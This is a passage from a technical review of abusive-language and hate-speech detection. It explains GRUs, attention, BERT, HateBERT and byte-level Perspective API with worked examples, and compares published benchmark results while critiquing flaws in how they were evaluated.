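hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here xₜ is the vector of the current word, σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability, and the W's, U's and b's are learned. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new state h̃. The update gate z controls how far the proposed state replaces the old one. If z is 0, the state doesn't change.

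A GRU reading "You are not clever" could have a hidden state with two numbers, one for a negation and one for negated praise. Both start at 0.

1. At "You" and "are", both update gates are close to 0, so the state stays the same.
2. At "not", the first number's update gate rises to 0.9 and its proposed value is close to 1. The number becomes 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. At "clever", the second number's update gate rises to 0.9. "Clever" contributes −1 to the proposed value, and the stored negation adds 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The proposed value is tanh(1.7), or 0.935, so the number becomes 0.84.

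In "You are clever", the first number is still 0 when the GRU reaches "clever". The proposed value is then tanh(−1), or −0.76, and the second number becomes −0.69. A reset gate of 0 at "clever" would have the same effect, because it would remove the stored negation from the calculation of the proposed value. A third number with the signs reversed could handle "stupid" and "not stupid".

Unlike a convolutional filter, a GRU can connect "not" with a word much later in the message if its update gate stays near 0 in between.

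### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional GRU adds a second GRU that starts at the last word. In the example, it reads "clever" first and stores the praise. At "not", it does the same calculation with the roles of the two words swapped and gets 0.84. "Are" and "You" leave this number unchanged. The network joins the two final states and passes them to logistic regression. If each 0.84 has a weight of 1.5, the probability of abuse is σ(2.52), or 0.93. For "You are clever", the forward number is −0.69 and the backward number stays at 0, so the probability is 0.26.

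Reading backward as well adds most in the middle of a message. At "not", the forward GRU has read only "You are not", but the backward one has already read "clever". The last state of a one-way GRU covers the whole message, which may explain why reading both ways hardly helped. Pavlopoulos and colleagues saw no improvement from it. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues got the same F1 of 0.777 on Wikipedia comments from a one-way and a bidirectional LSTM with the same word vectors.

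### Attention over words

A single final state has to represent the whole message. Attention instead uses the states at all k words, each with its own weight:

h_sum = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_k h_k

A small extra network gives each state a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the four states in "You are not clever" have scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 0.04, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.81. Most of the weighted sum comes from the state at "clever", which already includes the effect of "not".

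The weights also show which words mattered most, and a site could highlight these for its moderators. *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation* (Pavlopoulos et al., 2017) compared the weights with words that five annotators had marked as suspicious in 841 comments. Although no one had marked any words in the training data, the attention weights matched the annotators' marks better than a list that scored each word by how often moderators had rejected comments containing it.

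### How far the networks led n-gram classifiers

*Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) tested CNNs and LSTMs on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* (Lee, Yoon and Jung, 2018) used a larger collection with four labels: normal, spam, hateful and abusive. The table compares the best n-gram classifier in each study with the best single network on the same data. Scores are comparable only within a row. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each class by its size.

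| Study and data | Measure | N-grams | Network | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues, 16,000 tweets | Weighted F1 | 0.816 (words) | 0.839 (CNN) | 0.023 |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Greek news comments | AUC | 0.721 (characters) | 0.762 (GRU with attention) | 0.041 |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia attacks | AUC | 0.967 (characters) | 0.977 (GRU) | 0.010 |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia toxicity | AUC | 0.971 (characters) | 0.984 (GRU) | 0.013 |
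| Zhang and colleagues, seven sets of tweets | Micro-F1 | 0.73 to 0.90 (words) | 0.82 to 0.94 (CNN plus GRU) | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Lee and colleagues, 70,904 tweets | Weighted F1 | 0.783 (characters) | 0.805 (bidirectional GRU) | 0.022 |
| Van Aken and colleagues, Wikipedia comments | Macro-F1 | 0.776 (characters) | 0.783 (bidirectional GRU with attention) | 0.007 |
| Van Aken and colleagues, 2017 Twitter dataset | Macro-F1 | 0.764 (characters) | 0.791 (bidirectional GRU with attention) | 0.027 |

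The networks' largest leads over n-gram classifiers, up to 0.09, come from the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier did not use character n-grams. No network led a classifier that did use them by more than about 0.04.

*Using Convolutional Neural Networks to Classify Hate-Speech* (Gambäck and Sikdar, 2017) is missing from the table because it seems to include no n-gram classifier trained on the same tweets. Gambäck and Sikdar trained CNNs on 6,655 tweets, of which 84% were harmless and the rest racist, sexist or both. F1 was 0.783 with word2vec vectors, 0.770 with character n-grams as input, and 0.756 with random word vectors. They compared these results with an F1 of 0.739 for logistic regression, but the precision and recall reported for it match the figures Badjatiya and colleagues list for the larger dataset.

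The CNN also needed enough examples of each class. Over ten rounds of cross-validation, it found 728 of the 946 sexist tweets (77%) but only 30 of the 91 racist ones (33%).

Badjatiya and colleagues reported a much higher F1 of 0.930 for a combined method. They trained an LSTM, averaged its learned word vectors over each tweet, and classified the averages with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This score isn't valid because they also trained the LSTM on the test tweets, as Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018) point out in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*. Badjatiya and colleagues' claim that deep learning beat n-grams by about 18 points depends on this score.

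Their results for the networks alone are more modest. The CNN's lead of 0.023 is about as large as the standard deviation of the scores (0.01 to 0.025). The LSTM's F1 of 0.808 was lower than the 0.816 of a support vector machine with TF-IDF. It was also lower than the 0.829 of a simple network that ignores word order and averages word vectors, which it adjusts during training.

### How much of the gain came from word order?

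Pavlopoulos and colleagues took their Greek comments from Gazzetta, a sports news site whose moderators had accepted or rejected 1.6 million of them. They also used Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, and they ran those researchers' own n-gram classifier for comparison. To find out which parts of their network mattered, they removed them one at a time. These are the AUCs for Gazzetta (with 100,000 training comments) and for personal attacks on Wikipedia:

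| Method | Gazzetta | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with attention | 0.762 | 0.977 |
| GRU, last state only | 0.751 | 0.977 |
| GRU, average of all states | 0.740 | 0.929 |
| Attention over word vectors, no GRU | 0.750 | 0.971 |
| Average of word vectors, no GRU | 0.738 | 0.928 |
| CNN | 0.713 | 0.971 |
| Character n-grams | 0.721 | 0.967 |

The fourth method ignores word order. It gives each word a weight that depends only on the word itself, then adds up the weighted vectors. It still beat character n-grams on both sites, although a rerun in the team's other paper found a lower AUC on Wikipedia, 0.968. Letting a few important words count for more therefore accounts for most of the improvement over plain averaging on Wikipedia and about half on Gazzetta. Averaging can hide one insult in a long comment, as in the earlier "idiot" example, and it made even the GRU much worse on Wikipedia.

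Using word order also helped. Adding the GRU to a model with attention raised AUC by 0.012 on Gazzetta, about as much as attention alone had, and by 0.006 on Wikipedia.

The GRU also had an advantage on Gazzetta unrelated to its design. Its word vectors came from 5.2 million comments on the same site, while the n-gram classifier learned only from the 100,000 labelled ones. The CNN did worse than the n-gram classifier. It started from random vectors because these had worked better in preliminary tests.

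More labelled data made about as much difference as the choice of method. Training on 1.45 million comments raised the AUC of the GRU with attention from 0.762 to 0.796, and that of the CNN from 0.713 to 0.774. The n-gram program could not process that many comments, so there is no n-gram result at this size.

The labels also lowered the scores, because Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. Five annotators therefore relabeled 1,500 of the test comments, and on these the AUC of the GRU with attention rose from 0.797 to 0.847.

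Pavlopoulos and colleagues repeated Wulczyn and colleagues' comparison of classifiers with groups of paid workers, using Wikipedia comments. The GRU, a recurrent network, predicted the majority label about as well as seven workers did, while the convolutional network and the n-gram classifier each did about as well as four.

They also tested a way to split the work between the program and moderators. A site chooses what share of comments its moderators will check, and the program sets two thresholds to match. It accepts comments scoring below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one and leaves the rest to the moderators. When moderators checked half of the Gazzetta comments, at least 85% of the program's acceptances and at least 85% of its rejections were correct. When the program decided every case, 82% of its acceptances were correct but only 59% of its rejections were.

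### A CNN followed by a GRU

Zhang and colleagues combined a convolutional network (CNN) with a GRU, a type of recurrent network. The CNN applies 100 filters, each four words wide, and keeps each filter's highest score from each short stretch of text instead of from the whole message. These scores then go in order to the GRU, which the researchers hoped would connect phrases that are far apart, such as a mention of refugees early in a tweet and a call to deport them at the end.

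Adding the GRU to a plain CNN raised F1 by 0.01 on five of the seven datasets and made no difference on the other two. Further changes, such as randomly hiding some of the input during training so that the network doesn't rely on single words, raised F1 by about the same amount again. Tweets may be too short for a GRU to help much.

Some of the seven datasets overlap, so they are not independent tests. Five consist of tweets that Waseem had collected, alone or with Hovy, and three of those contain the same 6,594 tweets with different labels. The paper also claims gains of up to 13% over earlier studies, but the largest gain in its results table is 8 points.

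Micro-F1 is a poor measure for these data. When every message has exactly one label and the score covers all classes, it equals accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the 2017 Twitter dataset, 94.2% of the tweets are labelled "non-hate", so a program that never flags anything would score about 0.94. The combined network scored 0.94 and the support vector machine 0.89. The network's lead of 0.05 might therefore only mean that it flagged fewer tweets. In this dataset, 94% of the tweets that all three of their networks got wrong were hateful.

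Wang (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*, rebuilt this network and trained it on the same dataset with its original three labels. Wang then looked for the tweets that produced the highest value in each of the network's 100 final units. One unit responded to "you" followed by a noun phrase, a pattern for which Spertus had written a rule by hand in 1997. Others responded to tweets about sports or tweets in Dutch, which were in the data only because the keywords used to collect it also have harmless meanings. Many units had no clear meaning.

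Wang also replaced the words of a tweet one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how the prediction changed. In many long tweets that the network wrongly called offensive, the decision depended on a single word or word pair. In another test, she put each word of the vocabulary into the sentence "they call you ___". The network classified the sentence as hate speech for 101 words, including many slurs but also "waffle", "squid" and "boutta", a spelling of "about to". The network had apparently learned to associate some words with hate speech because of the words they appeared with in the training tweets, as linear classifiers do.

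### Where a bidirectional GRU helped

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the best CNN and the best logistic regression both had an F1 of 0.783. A plain bidirectional GRU reached 0.804. Adding attention lowered this to 0.800, and a component that groups tweets by topic raised it to 0.805.

Better detection of spam accounts for more than half of the GRU's lead. These are the F1 scores for each class:

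| Class | Share of tweets | Logistic regression, characters | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.5% | 0.866 | 0.870 |
| Spam | 13.8% | 0.457 | 0.547 |
| Abusive | 21.3% | 0.860 | 0.887 |
| Hateful | 4.4% | 0.283 | 0.287 |

The GRU was somewhat better than logistic regression at finding abusive tweets, but about the same at finding hateful ones, of which it found only 19%.

Lee and colleagues also gave the networks the tweet that each message replied to or quoted, which can matter a great deal to a human reader. Adding it changed overall F1 by no more than 0.003, although the CNN's F1 on hateful tweets rose from 0.263 to 0.309.

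### The 2018 Jigsaw competition

In December 2017, Jigsaw published a large set of Wikipedia comments for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition on the website Kaggle that ran into 2018. Entrants had to predict which of six labels applied to each comment, and a comment could have several. Of 223,549 comments, 21,384 were labelled toxic, 12,140 obscene, 11,304 insulting, 2,117 hateful towards a group, 1,962 severely toxic and 689 threatening, while 201,081 had no label. Jigsaw did not publish definitions of the labels.

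Van Aken and colleagues used these comments to compare CNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and logistic regression. They then combined these classifiers in an ensemble, which makes its decision from all their predictions. Boosted trees learned which classifiers were most reliable for each kind of comment.

The ensemble raised macro-F1 from the best single network's 0.783 to 0.791 on the Wikipedia comments, and from 0.791 to 0.793 on the 2017 Twitter dataset. On Wikipedia, the ensemble and the best network had the same AUC, 0.983. On Twitter, the ensemble's AUC was slightly lower than the best network's.

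An ensemble can only help if its members make different mistakes. Two versions of the same GRU with different word vectors made nearly the same predictions, with a correlation of 0.95. Logistic regression with character n-grams differed more from the networks, especially on threats, where its correlation with the GRU was 0.67. It was slightly better at detecting threats than the GRU or the CNN, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.71 and 0.73. An n-gram classifier can therefore be worth including in an ensemble of networks.

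The researchers then read 200 toxic Wikipedia comments that the ensemble had missed and 200 harmless ones that it had flagged. They also read all 55 hateful tweets it had missed and all 58 tweets it had wrongly flagged. A message could fall into several categories. All rows after the first seem to cover only messages whose labels the researchers accepted.

| Type of message | Missed, Wikipedia | Missed, Twitter | False alarms, Wikipedia | False alarms, Twitter |
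|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful label | 23% | 9% | 53% | 10% |
| No swear words | 50% | 18% | – | – |
| Swear words | – | – | 60% | 77% |
| Rare or misspelled words | 30% | 43% | 8% | 17% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% | – | – |
| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | 0% | – | – |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | 0% | – | – |
| Quotation or reference | – | – | 17% | 8% |

The ensemble missed "she looks like a horse", which contains no abusive word, and flagged an apology in which the writer used a swear word about himself. Word lists and linear classifiers had the same problems.

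The first row matters most for judging the scores. The researchers thought that more than half of the false alarms on Wikipedia were toxic. If they were right, about 840 of the ensemble's 1,581 false alarms were correct detections, and its true precision was higher than the published figure. But nobody else checked their judgments, and they had seen the ensemble's classifications.

### Words the network has never seen

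In Pavlopoulos and colleagues' GRU, all unknown words share a single vector, so the gates and attention weights can't distinguish "stuupid" from a rare surname.

Networks can also read a message character by character, but this worked badly on Twitter. In Lee and colleagues' study, a character-level GRU classified almost every tweet as normal. Mishra and colleagues built a GRU that composed all its word vectors from characters. Its macro-F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets was 0.724, compared with 0.780 for a GRU that started from ready-made word vectors. Character-based networks probably did worse because they had to learn from the labelled tweets alone what ready-made vectors already provide.

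Mishra and colleagues therefore kept the ready-made vectors and used characters only for the words that had none:

1. Train a GRU on the labelled messages and let the training adjust the word vectors.
2. Train a second network, a bidirectional LSTM, to read the characters of each known word and produce a vector as close as possible to the adjusted one.
3. When a new message contains an unknown word, use the vector that the second network produces from its spelling.

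If g is the second network and v is a word's adjusted vector, the training in step 2 minimises the average of

‖g(characters of the word) − v‖²

over the words in the training messages. The results look sensible. The nearest neighbours of "w0m3n", which was not in the training tweets, were "woman", "women" and "girls".

The researchers also added a simpler remedy. They joined the GRU's last state to ordinary counts of character n-grams and gave both to boosted trees. The macro-F1 scores show what each step contributed:

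| Method | Twitter | Wikipedia toxicity | Wikipedia attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.780 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| With character n-grams | 0.792 | 0.893 | 0.873 |
| With character n-grams and composed vectors | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.873 |

Nearly all of the gain came with the n-gram counts. Part of it could be due to the boosted trees, which replaced logistic regression in the same step. But another version used boosted trees throughout and summed the word vectors. In that version, adding n-grams raised F1 on Twitter from 0.759 to 0.793, and adding composed vectors raised it by only another 0.005.

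Mishra and colleagues did not test character n-grams without a network, so their scores don't show how much the GRU contributed. They also removed stopwords before training. If their list included "not", the GRU could not have learned what a negation does.

Composed vectors made even less difference on Wikipedia, probably because its comments contain fewer unusual spellings. About 14% of the distinct words in the Wikipedia data were missing from an English dictionary, compared with 32% on Twitter. Another version also used the surrounding characters to help detect insults that writers had split with spaces or hyphens. It raised F1 on Wikipedia attacks by 0.001 and slightly lowered it on Twitter.

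## How large was the gain from transformers?

When researchers tested transformers and earlier methods on the same messages, the transformer's F1 was usually up to 0.06 higher than that of the best earlier method. The difference reached 0.12 on a set of only 6,594 comments, but was almost zero in two other comparisons. A transformer uses the surrounding words to interpret each word, and it learns from ordinary text before it sees any labelled messages.

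### Splitting words into pieces

The input to a transformer is a series of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. One way to build such a vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring tokens that most often occur together in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words can still be built from smaller pieces.

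Bodapati, Gella and colleagues give an example of how splitting words into parts helps in *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*. A classifier that used whole words missed a Wikipedia comment about someone's "idiotic diatribes". BERT's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits "idiotic" into "idiot" and "ic". With these tokens as input, the classifier recognised the comment as an attack, presumably because it had learned about "idiot" from other comments.

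Tokens are less useful against disguised spellings. "Stupid" is common enough to have its own token, but a tokenizer has to break "stuupid" into pieces such as "stu", "up" and "id". The two spellings share three character trigrams but no tokens.

### How self-attention works

Self-attention computes a new vector for each token from the vectors of all the tokens in the message. The network first multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token to decide how much each one matters, then averages the values accordingly. For the whole message, the calculation is

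attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Without the division by √d, long keys would produce large scores, and softmax would give almost all the weight to a single token.

Take the phrase "not very clever", which is too long for a two-word convolutional filter. Suppose that d is 4, so that √d is 2, and that only two numbers in each value matter, one for negation and one for praise. The new vector for "clever" comes from these figures:

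| Token | Query of "clever" × key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value (negation, praise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| very | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| clever | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |

The weighted sum is (0.67, 0.24), so the vector for "clever" now contains a strong sign of negation. In "so very clever", if "so" has a score of 2 and a value of (0, 0), the weighted sum is (0, 0.58). A small network then processes each token's vector separately and can respond to the combination of negation and praise.

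The attention described in the previous section gave each word one weight for the whole message. Self-attention gives each token its own set of weights over all the tokens, so a three-token message has nine weights. It also links "not" to "clever" in one step, however many words separate them, whereas a GRU has to keep the negation in its memory through every word in between.

The formula itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position to its vector. Without this, the network could not distinguish "You are a genius and he is an idiot" from "He is a genius and you are an idiot".

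BERT's smaller version has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, and represents each token with 768 numbers. It has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Learning from hidden words

BERT's developers first trained it on books and English Wikipedia. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens, and the network has to predict them from the rest. For each hidden token, the penalty is

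loss = −ln(probability given to the right token)

If the hidden word in "You are such an ___" is "idiot" and the network assigns it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is already known.

Word2vec also learns by predicting words, but it gives each word one fixed vector. BERT computes a new vector each time a word occurs, so "stupid" has different vectors in "that stupid bug" and "you stupid man".

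Developers then fine-tune the network on labelled messages. They replace the part that predicts hidden words with a small classifier and continue training, usually adjusting all the parameters in small steps. This doesn't take long; the winner of a 2019 competition went through its 13,240 training tweets only twice.

This two-stage training suits abuse detection because labelled abuse is scarce. A GRU that starts with ready-made word vectors has to learn from the labelled messages how words combine, including how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it. BERT starts learning this during pretraining. To predict the last word of "She isn't clever, she is ___", it has to take the negation into account. It then needs the labelled messages mainly to learn what the annotators count as abuse.

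This explanation is plausible, but most studies test only pretrained transformers, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from pretraining and how much from self-attention.

### BERT on Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit

Bodapati and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments and compared it with two older kinds of classifier. They also gave the older classifiers text that BERT's tokenizer had already split, to see how much the tokens helped by themselves. These are the macro-F1 scores:

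| Method | Attacks | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word and word-pair vectors | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| The same, with BERT's tokens | 0.859 | 0.886 |
| CNN | 0.827 | 0.884 |
| CNN, with BERT's tokens | 0.834 | 0.893 |
| BERT | 0.895 | 0.906 |

BERT scored 0.022 higher than the CNN on toxicity, and using BERT's tokens in the CNN narrowed that gap by 0.009. The tokens made less difference on attacks, where BERT kept most of its lead.

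The researchers also built a vocabulary of tokens from the Wikipedia comments themselves, and with it the simplest classifier's weighted F1 on attacks fell from 0.933 to 0.815. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 0.80, so the drop probably reflects a fault in the setup rather than a general weakness of tokens learned from small datasets.

BERT did no better than the CNN on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Bodapati and colleagues could still download 11,170 of the 16,907 tweets, only 17 of them racist. They split these into five parts and tested the classifiers on each part in turn. Weighted F1 averaged 0.825 for BERT and 0.827 for the CNN. BERT's scores on the five parts ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, so the choice of test tweets affected the scores far more than the choice of network did.

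BERT had a larger lead on Reddit comments in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022), with an F1 of 0.886 compared with 0.800 for logistic regression. Perspective API scored 0.608 on the same comments. Giving BERT information about the Reddit community raised its F1 to at most 0.893. The comparison included no convolutional or recurrent network, which might have closed part of the gap between logistic regression and BERT.

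### OffensEval 2019

OffensEval was a competition in which teams trained detectors on the same tweets and submitted predictions for a hidden test set. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes the data, called OLID. The organisers collected 14,100 tweets by searching for phrases such as "you are" and "she is", political terms such as "gun control" and "liberals", replies to the news site Breitbart, and tweets that Twitter had marked as unsafe. Half of the tweets came from political searches.

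Annotators answered up to three questions about each tweet:

- Is it offensive? Any swearing counts, even in a tweet that attacks nobody.
- If so, does it insult or threaten a target?
- If it does, is the target an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation?

The organisers first asked two people to label each tweet and added a third when the two disagreed on any question, which happened about 40% of the time. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for the first question, but measured it on only 21 tweets.

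In 2019, 104 teams entered a competition to detect offensive tweets. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winner used BERT after splitting hashtags into words and replacing emoji. Pedersen (2019), in *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, entered two much simpler methods, a list of 563 words and a logistic regression. Two years later, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, trained an ordinary BERT on the same tweets five times and averaged the results.

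| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, the winning entry | 0.829 |
| Best entry without BERT, a CNN combined with recurrent networks | 0.806 |
| BERT, average of Caselli and colleagues' five runs | 0.803 |
| Organisers' CNN | 0.800 |
| Organisers' bidirectional LSTM | 0.750 |
| Pedersen's word list | 0.73 |
| Organisers' SVM with single words | 0.69 |
| Pedersen's logistic regression with TF-IDF | 0.68 |
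| Never flagging anything | 0.42 |

The winner's lead of 0.029 over the organisers' CNN amounts to only about 15 tweets. The test set had 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive, and the published scores imply that the winner got about 117 wrong and the CNN about 132. The winner was also the best of many entries, so luck may have helped its score. Caselli and colleagues' ordinary BERT beat the CNN by only 0.003.

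The ranking as a whole is better evidence for BERT. Seven of the top ten teams used it, but according to Bodapati and colleagues, only 8% of all entries did, or about eight teams. That would be very unlikely if BERT were no better than the other methods, unless the most skilled teams happened to choose it.

BERT's lead over the organisers' SVM was much larger, at 0.14. But the SVM used only single words, not the character n-grams that had helped earlier classifiers, and it found only 43% of the offensive tweets. Pedersen's logistic regression found 33%, and the word list found 53%. The list had an advantage similar to pretraining, because it included terms from outside the 13,240 training tweets, some of them from lists said to be in use at Google and Facebook.

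Some errors may be due to the labels. Pedersen found that "Dont believe the hype" was labelled "offensive", as was a tweet saying only that there was no need to be like that. Some tweets with swear words were labelled "not offensive", although all swearing is offensive under the organisers' definition.

BERT did not win every task. A hand-written keyword filter was the best entry at deciding whether an offensive tweet had a target, with a macro-F1 of 0.755. The same team came 76th at finding offensive tweets. The test set for the target task had only 27 tweets without a target, so a few lucky guesses could change the ranking considerably.

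### OffensEval 2020

In the 2020 competition, the best score for finding offensive English tweets rose to 0.920. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) suggest in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* that a much larger training set helped. It contained more than nine million tweets. Four programs trained on OLID, including an LSTM and BERT, had labelled them.

The two years' scores are not comparable, however, because the test sets were so different. In 2020, the programs also selected likely offensive tweets for the test set, and people then checked those tweets. The organisers added 2,500 tweets that the programs had labelled clean, but nobody checked these by hand. They make up 89% of the clean test tweets, so a detector that gave the same labels as the four programs would score well even where people would have disagreed. Tweets that the programs could not label confidently may also have been less likely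 to enter the test set, which would make it easier.

The winning team combined several versions of ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer parameters, and fine-tuned them on the 2019 labels. It used none of the nine million labels, but it did pretrain the networks further on the new tweets by having them predict hidden words.

The top 59 entries were within 0.02 of each other, and the first ten all used BERT-type transformers. By then the choice of transformer made little difference on this test set. The keyword filter's 2019 success did not recur. The test set for that task had 1,072 untargeted tweets, up from 27, and the best entries were all based on transformers.

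The competition also covered four other languages, and transformers won in each. Pretraining should help most when there is little training data, and the Danish task came closest to that, with 2,961 training comments, 384 of them offensive. A BERT pretrained on Danish won with 0.812, while a team that used no neural network came sixth with 0.774. But only 41 of the test comments were offensive, so the lead of 0.04 is a rough estimate.

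### HateBERT and the banned Reddit communities

BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, which contain little of the language people use to insult each other online. Caselli and colleagues therefore continued its pretraining on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The network again predicted hidden words, so nobody had to label the messages. The additional training took 18 days on one graphics processor.

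Only about 17% of the messages contained a word from the researchers' list of strongly offensive terms. The researchers selected whole communities, so they collected many hostile messages that a keyword search would have missed, along with ordinary conversation.

To see what had changed, the researchers had both networks fill in the last word of sentences such as "Women are ___". BERT's top predictions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". The new network, HateBERT, produced three insults about intelligence.

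They then fine-tuned both networks on three datasets. AbusEval consists of the OLID tweets, relabeled so that swearing that attacks nobody no longer counts. HatEval contains 13,000 tweets labeled for hate speech against women and migrants. The table gives the average macro-F1 over five runs ± the standard deviation.

| Dataset | BERT | HateBERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.008 | 0.006 |
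| AbusEval | 0.727 ± 0.008 | 0.765 ± 0.006 | 0.038 |
| HatEval | 0.480 ± 0.008 | 0.516 ± 0.007 | 0.036 |

The gain on OLID is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on AbusEval is clear, and both datasets use the same tweets, so the difference must come from the labels. A detector can find many of OLID's offensive tweets by their swear words, which BERT can learn from the labelled data. For AbusEval it also has to recognise whether the swearing is used to attack someone, and more training on abusive conversations may help with that.

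BERT and HateBERT both did badly on HatEval. BERT's F1 for hateful tweets was 0.633, but flagging every tweet as hateful would have given 0.589. The best entry in the original competition had a macro-F1 of 0.651, well above HateBERT's 0.516.

One of the banned communities, devoted to mocking fat people, contributed so many messages that Caselli and colleagues list its influence as a known problem. The benefit also depended on the labels used for fine-tuning. HateBERT did better than BERT on AbusEval after fine-tuning on OLID (0.750 against 0.726), but worse on OLID after fine-tuning on HatEval (0.543 against 0.572).

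### Perspective API without a vocabulary

A fixed vocabulary is a problem for a service that must handle many languages, new slang and deliberate misspellings. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer that instead takes in bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and most emoji take four or more.

The network learns how to group the bytes:

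1. At each position, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
2. It gives each block a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax.
3. It adds up the weighted vectors of the blocks, so that the best-scoring block counts most.
4. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the text, and passes the result to ordinary transformer layers.

If "stupid" is written as "stuupid", most of the bytes stay the same, so the network can use byte groups it learned from the normal spelling. It was pretrained on about 4.6 billion comments and messages from online forums and other sources, mixed equally with ordinary web text in many languages. In pretraining, the network had to restore hidden stretches of text that averaged 20 bytes.

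Lees and colleagues compared it with the existing Perspective API and with a version of BERT that they had pretrained on the same comments. On real comments sent to the service, the scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Model | English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Perspective API | 0.974 | – |
| Multilingual BERT, 235 million parameters | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| Byte-based network, 102 million parameters | 0.977 | 0.910 |
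| Byte-based network, 268 million parameters | 0.977 | 0.919 |

In English, BERT was slightly better than the new network, which improved on the existing service by only 0.003. The main gain was in other languages, and it may not come entirely from using bytes, because the networks also differed in their pretraining and structure. Another network, which used tokens and had 278 million parameters, averaged 0.906, close to the byte-based networks.

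Jigsaw deployed the byte-based network, but websites that use it will need a replacement when the API closes at the end of 2026.

### Thirty-eight models on the same posts

Abusaqer and colleagues also tested five transformers on their 48,049 merged posts. The best was RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook pretrained on more text. The posts come from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the 2017 Twitter dataset and 6,594 comments that a company called Impermium released for a competition on detecting insults. In five-fold cross-validation, the results were:

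| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.5% | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Boosted trees with TF-IDF | 88.6% | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.896 |
| SVM with TF-IDF | 88.5% | 0.943 | 0.852 | 0.895 |
| Logistic regression with TF-IDF | 87.8% | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.890 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 86.7% | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.882 |
| CNN with several filter widths | 86.1% | 0.905 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
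| Single decision tree with TF-IDF | 85.4% | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| Flagging every post | 57.8% | 0.578 | 1.000 | 0.732 |

All the F1 scores look high because 58% of the posts count as hateful. Even flagging every post gives an F1 of 0.73, and a single decision tree gives 0.87.

RoBERTa's lead of 0.03 over the best older methods is still a useful improvement. It made about a quarter fewer errors than the boosted trees. It missed about 2,100 hateful posts, compared with 4,100 for the SVM, but raised about 2,000 false alarms, compared with the SVM's 1,400. Part of this difference may come from the thresholds for classifying a post as hateful.

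The comparison may slightly favour the neural networks and transformers. Abusaqer and colleagues stopped training these models when their results no longer improved, but don't mention a separate validation set. If they used the test posts to decide when to stop, these models' scores are a little too high. Even with this possible advantage, the GRU and the CNN did worse than logistic regression.

### When "offensive" counts as "hateful"

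Abusaqer and colleagues put all the hostile labels into one class called "hateful". Of the 27,761 posts in that class, 19,190 (69%) are tweets that the annotators of the 2017 dataset had judged offensive but not hateful. Only 1,430 come from that dataset's hate speech class.

Merging hate speech and other offensive language into one class removes the hardest part of the original task, which was telling them apart. F1 on those tweets was then 0.979 for RoBERTa, 0.976 for the boosted trees and 0.968 for a single decision tree. But 83% of the tweets are now positive, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.91.

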